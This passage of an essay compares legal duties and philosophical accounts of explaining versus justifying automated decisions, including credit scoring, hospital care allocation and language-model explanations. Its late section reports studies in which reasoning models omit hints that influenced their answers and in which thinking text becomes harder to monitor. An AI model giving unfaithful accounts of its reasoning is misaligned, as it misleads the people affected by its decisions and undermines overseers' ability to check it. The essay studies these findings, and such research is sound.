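American courts had been more willing to accept secrecy. Górski cites a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a reoffending risk score, in which the courts allowed a proprietary algorithm to remain unexplained because there were separate reasons for the decision. The operator had refused CK because of the assessment, so she had no separate reasons to examine.

The European procedure doesn't guarantee that CK will see the formula. The consumer-law blog calls it a first step, because credit agencies had long refused to reveal how they weight people's data and consumers still can't demand the weights directly. Palazzo worries that the balancing could hinder accountability and argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases.

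In a confidential examination, someone with the formula and CK's data can recalculate her score and catch a false explanation, which she can't do from a letter alone. But the examiner needs time and technical skill, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert even to decide what to ask for.

### Other duties to explain a refusal

The GDPR may entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation, as may two other EU laws, the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require creditors to explain why they refused credit.

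| Rule | When it applies | What the company must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | a decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | a credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
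| US Regulation B | a refusal of credit, whether a person or a model decided | the specific principal reasons |

#### The AI Act

*Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, limits the right to people affected by a decision in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is on that list, and EU or national law may add exceptions.

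Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. Suppose a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a model's ranking and the applicant's letter. A list of SHAP scores might explain the ranking, but it would not show whether the recruiter followed the ranking or had other reasons. A post hoc explanation of the model can therefore explain only part of such a decision.

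Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" and doesn't mention accuracy. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR applies here too, because both rights are meant to let people challenge a decision. That seems right, since a false explanation is no basis for a complaint, but the CJEU has not ruled on this. BEUC also wants people to learn enough to notice biased data or missing human oversight, which counterfactuals and feature scores would not normally reveal.

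The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR's right does, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over it in credit scoring. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect. It will matter most to people such as the job applicant, who did not ask for credit and whose case a human decided.

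Article 86's starting date has become complicated. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date for Article 86. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. It doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

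The right has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so a company could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the new dates for high-risk systems but doesn't address this gap.

The amended law covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that installs a hiring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to explain a rejection under Article 86.

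#### Consumer credit in Europe

Borrowers have a better chance of getting an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026. Automated processing only has to be "involved" in the credit check, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve the result. The directive would cover the refused loan applicant, but probably not CK, who wanted a phone contract.

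Górski finds it unclear what the duty requires. A lender might explain the "logic" of a credit check by mentioning that it used AI, listing the data, describing the average effect of each feature, or giving the reasons for one refusal. He considers the GDPR a good guide because its wording is so similar. If courts agree, the lender will have to explain the individual result faithfully, as the CJEU's judgment requires. A post hoc explanation could meet that requirement, but it would also have to cover the risks of the automated processing, which feature scores and counterfactuals leave out.

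#### Refused credit in the United States

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the passing score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a post hoc explanation qualifies only if it correctly identifies those factors. The lender doesn't have to explain how those factors affected the decision. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

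Feature attribution therefore suits the American rule better than the CJEU's judgment. Under the American rule, a lender could list only the payment record and the age of the account in its letter to the refused loan applicant. It wouldn't have to add that improving either one would have been enough to get the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had applied the rule to opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that complexity was no defence. Lenders who used post hoc methods had to be able to validate the accuracy of those methods, and the CFPB warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that lenders couldn't pick a reason from a sample form if it didn't match the real one. For instance, a lender couldn't cite insufficient income if the model had marked the applicant down because of their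 profession.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But current federal guidance includes no warning that an opaque model may prevent them from doing so.

#### Reasons for the standard

A lender can comply with any of these rules without defending the standard it applied. The American commentary, for example, requires a lender to disclose the age of an applicant's car if that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

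Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive does restrict the standard itself, by requiring credit checks to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. A borrower could complain that a lender used something else, such as data from social networks. But the lender doesn't have to persuade each applicant that the features it chose deserve the weight it gives them.

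European guidelines on the GDPR go further. Górski reports that they also call for companies to explain why they consider each category of data pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. The CJEU cited these guidelines when it held that companies need not disclose a full algorithm, but it did not include those reasons in the right to an explanation. If CK's address had counted against her, Dun & Bradstreet would have to make clear that it had used the address, but the judgment wouldn't require it to explain why living there should make it harder to get a phone contract.

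## Allocating health care: explained decisions that still need justifying

European law can require a credit agency to disclose that it used a customer's address, but it doesn't require the agency to justify doing so. Justification matters even more when hospitals have to ration care. Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use algorithms to help choose patients.

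Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent. Among the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients studied, Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

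But Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor. An algorithm that predicts spending therefore ranks Black patients as if they needed less care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally ill patients had had the same chance of being selected automatically, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those selected instead of 17.7 percent.

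They also trained new models to predict different outcomes for the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

### What a perfect explanation of the score leaves open

Suppose the hospital could explain every score exactly. Two patients have the same five chronic conditions. One saw specialists all year, and their care cost $12,000. The other couldn't take time off work and missed appointments, so their care cost $7,000 and the algorithm gives them a lower score. Exact SHAP values would attribute much of the difference in scores to past spending. Using a counterfactual explanation, the hospital could truthfully tell the second patient that they would have got a place if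 their care had cost more last year.

Both explanations are faithful, and the patient would find no mistakes in their figures, but neither justifies using spending to decide who gets a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill people were, which the algorithm was not designed to predict.

Whether cost is a suitable target depends on the programme's purpose. If a hospital runs the programme to save money, it has a reason to look for expensive patients, although avoidable cost would suit that purpose better than total cost. If it wants to help the people who would benefit most, it could justify using cost only by showing that spending tracks benefit, which is doubtful when some people spend little because they can't reach a doctor. If the programme is for the sickest patients, cost is a poor substitute for a measure of illness. Someone has to choose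 between these purposes and defend the choice, and explaining how the score works doesn't justify it.

### Rules without reasons

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before trained models became common. Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied handwritten rules and could explain their advice by listing the rules they had used. These explanations were faithful, but doctors still found them unsatisfying.

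William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) discusses a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could report that it had lowered the dose because the patient's blood calcium was high, but it couldn't explain that high calcium makes digitalis more likely to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The programmers knew this was the reason for the rule but left it out because the program worked well without it.

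Swartout solved this by writing down the medical facts and the general principles of treatment, and having a second program derive the adviser from them. That program recorded each step, so the adviser could trace a rule back to the facts and principles it was derived from.

A medical fact was enough to justify the dose because everyone agreed on the aim of keeping the patient's heart beating regularly. Justifying the care-management algorithm would take more than a record of how it was derived. The record would show that the developers chose cost as the target, but people could still disagree about whether they should have.

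### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic and colleagues, who criticised LIME for rationalising decisions, think organisations should justify their decisions and stop trying to explain their models. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action, in which an explanation gives the reason that moved someone to act (the motivating reason) and a justification gives reasons that count in favour of the act (normative reasons).

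In their example, John gives blood because he wants the service to test it for a disease he may have caught. That explains what he did. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so he had most reason not to donate.

A model has no motives, so the closest thing it has to a motivating reason is whatever in its workings produced the output. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide this kind of reason but don't. They add that these methods don't provide normative reasons either, because fitting a simpler formula to a model has nothing to do with morality. In their account, a justification is an ethically acceptable argument for how a system distributes expected benefits and harms.

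They use two medical systems to show how little an explanation may contribute. Researchers at Stanford trained a neural network on health records to predict which patients would die within 3 to 12 months, so that hospitals could offer them palliative care. Knowing how the network produced a forecast doesn't help a doctor with the difficult question of whether to share it with the patient. The other system allocates donated organs. A patient near the bottom of the queue needs to know whether the order is fair. That depends on how far it reflects factors such as need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life gained, and on whether it ignores race and religion.

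#### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues conclude that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. To show that it isn't necessary, they point to paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

This comparison is partly fair, but a trial only tests a drug against the outcome the researchers chose to measure. The care-management algorithm would have passed a trial of how well it predicted cost. To trust it, a hospital would also have needed to know what it was predicting and why, which is already a modest explanation.

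To show that explanation isn't sufficient, they imagine a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, but the example also shows why understanding is useful. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a check of overall outcomes could easily miss the rule, while anyone who read the algorithm would find it at once.

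#### A queue of a hundred patients

The organ queue also raises the question of whether a decision can be justified without the facts about how it was made. Babic and colleagues imagine 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is in position 57.

They find this order hard to justify but consider one possible defence, that somebody drew the places at random. A fair lottery might justify the result even if it looks lopsided, although they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.

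That defence works only if there really was a lottery. A random draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have very good reason to doubt that there was one. To answer him, the hospital would have to show how it had produced the list. A justification that appeals to a procedure therefore depends on a true explanation of what happened.

Whether an unequal result counts against an allocation principle depends on what caused it. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues would want to know why. The principle may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it might not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. They would also object if the hospital quietly switched to prioritizing the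 poorest patients to even out the numbers, because it would owe people an account of what changed and why.

Babic and colleagues don't want a justification for every output. Justifying each trade by a stock-trading algorithm would make no sense, but they think people can claim a justification when a decision concerns something scarce and important, such as medical care. For decisions between these extremes, people might have to apply for one. Having to give reasons checks the decision-maker's power, since others can attack the reasons. It also shows respect to a patient who won't get what they need, even if the reasons change nothing. They recognise that organisations might use justifications merely to keep people quiet, and they don't count that as a reason to require them.

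### A second model that supplies the reasons

Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justification, because facts in training data can't settle which moral principle to follow. A proposal called Justifiable AI would automate it. One model, which may be a black box, recommends a decision. A second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, then generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. A human reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The argument doesn't have to match how the first model reached its recommendation.

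The proposal's defenders illustrate it with the case of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would also cause mouth ulcers and spoil his appetite. Shared meals are important in Dave's culture, and he would see little point in living without them. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The model recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which is correlated with his preferences and his risk of side effects.

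Susan and Dave would learn from a faithful explanation that ethnicity had affected the recommendation, and they might well suspect prejudice and reject good advice. An argument about side effects and the importance of food would help Susan see what she had overlooked. She could also check it easily by asking Dave whether he feels that way.

#### When the less reliable system has better reasons

Defenders of Justifiable AI hold that the more reliable system's answer isn't always the one to accept. Suppose system A is right 99 percent of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80 percent of the time and gives reasons for its answers. If they disagree, most people would accept A's answer. Defenders reply that the choice should depend on B's argument, which may include a fact showing that this is one of the 1 percent of cases A gets wrong.

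That is correct in principle, but the argument has to be very good. If the systems answer yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently, A is right and B is wrong in 19.8 percent of all cases, while B is right and A is wrong in 0.8 percent. When they disagree, A is therefore about 25 times as likely to be right, before the reader considers the arguments. To justify siding with B, a reader would have to be convinced by B's arguments about 25 times as often when B is right as when B is wrong. A reader who accepts 90 percent of B's arguments when B is right would have to accept fewer than 4 percent of them when B is wrong.

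The defenders admit that people are imperfect judges of arguments. They reply that any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a bad inference, and that people spot mistakes more easily in other people's reasoning than in their own. An experienced doctor may well spot an obvious medical error in an argument. It is harder to spot the problem when each statement is true but the argument leaves something out.

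#### Good reasons applied unequally

Suppose a bank rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the second model generates the reasonable explanation that careful lenders require 720. The bank also approves white applicants in similar circumstances with scores of 660, and the second model generates equally reasonable explanations based on a more relaxed standard. Someone who read only one explanation at a time would not notice that the standards differ.

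Defenders of Justifiable AI raise this example themselves. They propose checking that the justifications are consistent with each other, which they think would work better than looking inside the model. This check would expose the two standards, but so would comparing the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

The defenders also claim that people can challenge a decision without knowing how a model reached it, because the decision is correct or incorrect whatever produced it. But the second model's defence of refusing the loan applicant might mention only the new account, which many lenders would consider a fair reason for caution. A wrongly recorded missed payment would then go undiscovered.

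### Who owes reasons to whom

An argument about one patient or borrower does not address a problem in the design of the whole system. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, compare such arguments to a report on a car crash. The driver wakes up in hospital, asks why the car crashed and receives an account of the forces on the wheel. The account may be accurate, but the driver wants Ford to justify why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car.

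They make the same complaint about an imaginary tool that lets Facebook users change their details and see how their News Feed would change. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats, but he would not learn why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement. Worse, he might feel that Facebook had justified its choices and stop asking about them.

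For Gillis and Simons, an organisation is accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a penalty if the justification is inadequate. They doubt that individuals can hold organisations accountable in this way, because people struggle to understand even simple disclosures, and a decision about one person can't reveal a pattern. They want organisations to answer to regulators with enough money, information and power. A regulator would ask the organisation to justify the system's goals, the outcome the model predicts, the training data, the features and the part that humans play.

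A question about the predicted outcome directly addresses the fault in the care-management algorithm. A vendor might still have replied that cost is a convenient and widely used measure of need, and a regulator without health records might have believed it. Gillis and Simons say that companies could support their answers with data where relevant, and in this case the data would have been essential.

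#### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, would put much of this information before the public. Their proposal has four parts, which a hospital could apply to its care programme like this:

| What the hospital publishes | Example from the care programme |
|---|---|
| The goal and any moral limits | help patients with complex needs, without racial bias |
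| How it turns the goal into something measurable | rank patients by predicted cost |
| How well the system performs, and how the hospital tested it | errors in predicted cost, for each group |
| Proof that it applies the same rule to everyone | records of which version scored each patient |

From the first two rows, an outsider could have objected that cost is not the same as need. Loi and colleagues want an organisation to state its choices clearly enough for people to criticise them, and they don't expect everyone to accept what it publishes.

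Their own example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its designers treat stopping an innocent fan as just as bad as letting in a terrorist, so they train the system to make as few errors as possible. Security experts could object to that choice. If one of 50,000 visitors is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in makes one error, while a system that catches the terrorist but also stops ten innocent fans makes ten and would count as worse.

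Publishing the design doesn't justify a particular decision, since even a good system makes mistakes. To justify particular decisions, Loi and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions. They regard all of an algorithm's decisions as justified, including those based on wrong predictions, if it has defensible goals, meets them well enough and applies the same rule to everyone. They imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery but makes an exception for the head physician's son. The exception is unfair even if the lottery is a good system, and if everyone who wanted an exception got one, there would be no lottery.

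This is a plausible answer to a patient who was unlucky in a forecast, but a poor one to a patient whose file is missing two diagnoses. The hospital applied its rule consistently to the file, but it didn't treat that patient like others who were equally ill. Such a patient needs to see the data and know which entries affected the decision.

#### Reasons for the person affected

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) focus on the person affected by a decision. They use "justification" to mean the norms and values behind the use of a system, as distinct from generated text that rationalises a single output. They want justifications to present several points of view, invite objections and suit the relationship between the organisation and the recipient.

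Kolářová and Schmude sketch what this could look like for a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until Austria halted it in 2020. One sheet gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. They suggest another sheet on whether the system meets those principles. Without it, a jobseeker would have only the agency's word. Kolářová and Schmude agree with Gillis and Simons that institutions, not the people they govern, should be responsible for checking whether the system is legitimate.

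People may accept reasons more readily when they helped choose them. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project by Lee and colleagues in which community members decided how an algorithm for distributing donated food should balance income, travel time and access to food. These members became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food to somebody else.

Górski, arguing from the way courts work, separates how somebody reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons they can give for it (the context of justification). Nobody expects judges to describe their brain activity during a trial. But a judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons for the ruling, and under Polish law can't simply state that the expert has settled the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give reasons for its decisions. He is working on a system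 in which language models would draft such justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. If the rules encode how the scoring works, as he intends, the drafts would be tied more closely to the decision than the arguments in Justifiable AI are.

#### Must the recipient be convinced?

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) add a condition that most of the other proposals lack. They think a justification succeeds when the person affected can accept the decision as legitimate, even if it went against them. They describe four kinds of reasons an organisation might offer: technical soundness, legal or social norms, values the recipient shares, and arguments the two sides have worked through together.

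They apply this to Parcoursup, the French platform that has matched school leavers with university courses since 2018. About 23,000 applicants a year appeal to the education authorities. The ministry can defend the matching algorithm as technically advanced and lawful, but rejected students mostly complain that good students deserve the course they want, and standard letters don't address this. Tajouri and colleagues consider real dialogue the most promising approach, though they doubt that French universities have the staff for it.

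Dialogue also needs honest participants. In one case that Tajouri and colleagues report, the rules for admission to master's courses forbid selection by grades, but a programme director admitted that it happens. They also imagine a company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Some applicants might find that reason acceptable, although the company's real aim is to keep out poorer people and ethnic minorities.

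Acceptance is therefore a doubtful test of justification, since people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones. A patient who is fairly passed over for a liver may never accept the result, but it would be odd to say that this makes the hospital's decision less justified. Babic and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they hold that justification depends on whether the reasons are good.

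### If we already knew the acceptable reasons

In *A misdirected principle with a catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that we need to explain decisions, not the people or machines that make them. Babic and colleagues present their account of justification as a way to follow his suggestion. But his "catch" is a problem for them as well as for defenders of explicability.

People ask for an explanation to check whether a decision rested on acceptable considerations, so they must know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if they can list these considerations, they could write an ordinary program that uses only those, and they wouldn't need machine learning. Without such a list, they can't use the explanation to judge the decision.

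If the hospital thinks the sickest patients should come first in the care programme, it could use a short rule that ranks patients by their number of chronic conditions. But a list of conditions doesn't show how much weight each one deserves. Kidney failure matters more than mild asthma, and the hospital may need data to find out how much more. It could train a model to set the weights and still publish a short scorecard, as Rudin recommends.

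The catch matters less when a model estimates a fact that people already accept as a reason. A broken wrist is a good reason to put on a cast, but no list of pixels would be, so a doctor can't write a rule in terms of pixels and may well need a neural network to read the X-ray. The fracture justifies the cast, and tests of the network's accuracy justify believing that there is a fracture. Cases like the care-management score are difficult because people disagree about which fact the model should estimate.

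### Can a justification stand on its own?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar objects to replacing explanation with justification. He argues that people who hold power over others must be able to show that they had the authority to use it and followed proper procedures, which good reasons for the outcome can't show.

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee decides that places should go to the sickest patients, but the software vendor ranks patients by cost. One very ill patient is also expensive and gets a place. The hospital could justify that decision, but nobody could tell from the justification that the vendor had overruled the committee.

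Babic and colleagues would answer with their own comparison to the courts. When an American appeals court reviews a ruling, it looks at the reasons in the written opinion and doesn't try to discover what moved the judge. But courts can safely do this because other rules deal with the judge's motives. Judges must step aside from cases where they have a financial interest, and a ruling bought with a bribe can't stand, however well the judge justified it. So the comparison supports Lazar at least as much as them.

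Defenders of Justifiable AI take the opposite view most openly. They imagine a banker who requires a credit score of 700 from everyone but uses an algorithm with a hidden threshold of 710 for Indian applicants. No Indian applicant happens to score between the two, so the algorithm doesn't change the banker's decisions. The defenders call this procedure fair because the banker makes the decisions. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 did apply, they expect the banker would notice the odd refusal and overrule it. This relies heavily on a banker who may see hundreds of recommendations a week.

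If the second model produces an argument for whatever the first one recommends, the existence of an argument is no evidence that the recommendation is right. Doctors would have to judge how good the argument is. (Language models' explanations of their own decisions can also misrepresent how they made them.) A hospital could test whether the arguments are useful by having the second model produce one for the opposite recommendation for the same patient. If doctors found both equally convincing, they would know to ignore them.

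Zerilli and colleagues accused critics of holding algorithms to a double standard, but Zerilli still thinks that people need some explanation to judge whether a decision is justified. How much they need depends on the decision. A pharmacist can check a dose of digitalis against the patient's blood tests without knowing who or what proposed it. When a decision is supposed to treat people alike, somebody has to know what rule the organisation applied to the others. When a decision rests on a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, the outcome isn't known yet, so the reasons to believe the forecast have to come from how the forecaster works or from its record.

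### Which disagreements are real

Babic and colleagues call explanation unnecessary, while Gillis and Simons write that justification requires it, but they mean different things by "explanation". Babic and colleagues mean an account of how a model works, such as a list of LIME coefficients. Gillis and Simons mean whatever an organisation must disclose to defend its system, and they agree that technical detail about the model is often irrelevant. Both would want the hospital to say that it ranked patients by cost and to give its reasons. Kolářová and Schmude use "normative explanations" as another name for justifications. Floridi and colleagues included the question of who is responsible in the principle of explicability from the start, so that principle already covers much of what these writers ask for.

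Justifiable AI and Lazar disagree about whether it matters how a decision was actually made. Justifiable AI holds that good reasons are enough, while Lazar thinks a hospital that reached the right answer in the wrong way has still done something wrong. Loi and colleagues are closer to Lazar than their emphasis on justification suggests, because they require proof that the organisation followed its published rule. The examples of the lottery and the ethics committee support Lazar's view when the decision-maker has power over people who can't go elsewhere. Where a good argument came from matters much less when a doctor is only giving advice that the patient is free to refuse.

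The writers also disagree about whether a machine may write the justification and who should receive it. The care-management study supports Gillis and Simons on who should receive it. No patient could have discovered from their own score that equally ill people were getting different treatment; researchers needed almost 50,000 records to show it. But patients would still need to see their own data, because a regulator who corrected the target would not notice two diagnoses missing from one file.

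## Language models: what they say about a decision and what happens inside them

Organisations increasingly use language models to write explanations for rejected applicants. The organisation gives the model its rules, the application and the decision, and the model writes a few fluent sentences. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether acting on such explanations would change the decision.

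In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and under the federal rules either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B, a small model, was that the family's assets were over the limit, and it cited the right regulation. Everything in the explanation was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

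### True reasons that don't help

The same thing can happen with the small loan model. If an applicant has a low income, a missed payment and a new account, the low income is one sufficient reason for the refusal, and the missed payment and new account together are another. A useful explanation has to name at least one fact from each reason, such as the income and the missed payment.

Arunkumar V's test works the same way. An explanation passes if changing some of the facts it cites, and nothing else, would reverse the decision. The change can't alter the request itself, so if a student was refused a grant, switching the application to a different grant doesn't count. A computer that has the rules can check this exactly.

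The study uses simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Three set eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, acting on any one of them alone was almost never enough. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so acting on any one of them was enough.

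Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals. The standard instruction included the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program tested those facts against the rules.

When a refusal had several reasons, 74 to 97 percent of a model's explanations gave a true reason, depending on the model. The share that passed the test ranged from 23 to 99 percent. The five most advanced models scored at least 92 percent, and the smallest scored between 23 and 70 percent. Among explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the person with a refusal.

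Even the pass rates overstate the quality of the explanations, because an explanation can pass without suggesting the change that works. Arunkumar V also had 13 of the models, mostly small ones, address the applicant directly, and then made exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked for 8 to 56 percent of explanations, depending on the model.

Checking whether the reasons are true does not catch this failure. Three language models serving as judges were asked whether the reasons were true, and they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings did little to distinguish explanations that worked from ones that didn't. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97 percent of the time.

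Telling the models to say what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Telling them to name every rule behind the refusal raised the weaker models' pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three small models did best when a program first worked out all the reasons from the rules and gave them the list, passing 95 percent of the time on average. An agency that has its rules in a computer can produce such a list too, so the language model only has to put the reasons into words.

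Some applicants can't do anything to get a different decision, because a fact such as their citizenship rules them out. The study didn't measure whether the models' responses to these applicants mention this.

### Testing a model's account of its own answer

In that study the rules made the decision and the language model only described it. If a bank lets a language model read applications and decide, the bank has no rule to compare the explanation with. It can ask the model why it refused someone, but this self-explanation is just more text from the same model.

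Researchers test self-explanations by changing an input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. For example, they might ask a model a multiple-choice question and, if it answers B, ask again with a hint that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches for which the explanation mentions the hint. A bank could run the same test by changing only the applicant's sex on an application. If the decision changes and both explanations mention only payment history, they have left out the effect of the applicant's sex.

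Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to answer "(A)" to the next question, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

Newer "reasoning" models write out a long train of thought before they answer, but their explanations can still be unfaithful. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them, and mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time.

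*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on a wider range of reasoning models and found large differences between them. Models in every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Acknowledgment rates also differed sharply between the thinking and the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its thinking texts and in none of its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8 percent of its thinking texts and 5.3 percent of its answers. An applicant who receives only the answer would therefore miss an influence that the bank could find in the thinking text.

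These rates depend on the grading method. Overall faithfulness in *Lie to Me* was 69.7 percent under one method and 82.6 percent under another, mostly because their results differed on hints involving flattery or consistency. The test also covers only the influences that researchers insert, so a model that always mentions hints may still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode affected its decision.

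The thinking text may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's thinking text harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A language model's explanation of its own process can be wrong even when it is harmless. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. But the model's explanation described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

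The explanation describes a different method from the one the model used, so it doesn't show where the model's arithmetic might go wrong. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to check the sum. It might also not trouble a defender of Justifiable AI, which asks for good arguments rather than accurate accounts of how a decision was reached.

### Looking for the circuit

The researchers examined the network and found how it actually adds numbers. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, and much of it is a search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular piece of its computation. A circuit query is a precise question about those parts, such as "Which ten neurons would be enough to produce this answer on their own?"

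In the network version of the loan model, neuron *a* is 1 when an applicant has both a bad record and a new account, and neuron *b* is 1 when *a* is 0. The output neuron approves the loan when income and *b* are both 1. For the refused applicant with a high income, a missed payment and a new account, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

Researchers can test whether a neuron matters by deleting it, which usually means fixing its output at zero. Deleting *a* turns *b* on, and the network approves the applicant, but deleting both makes it refuse again. The output neuron alone is therefore a "sufficient circuit" for this refusal, but it is useless because without *b* it refuses everybody. A circuit can match the network on one case (locally) and still fail to match it on others (globally).

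Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such queries are for standard layered networks. Their main results are:

| Query | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
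| The number of sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | P | open |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | P | open |

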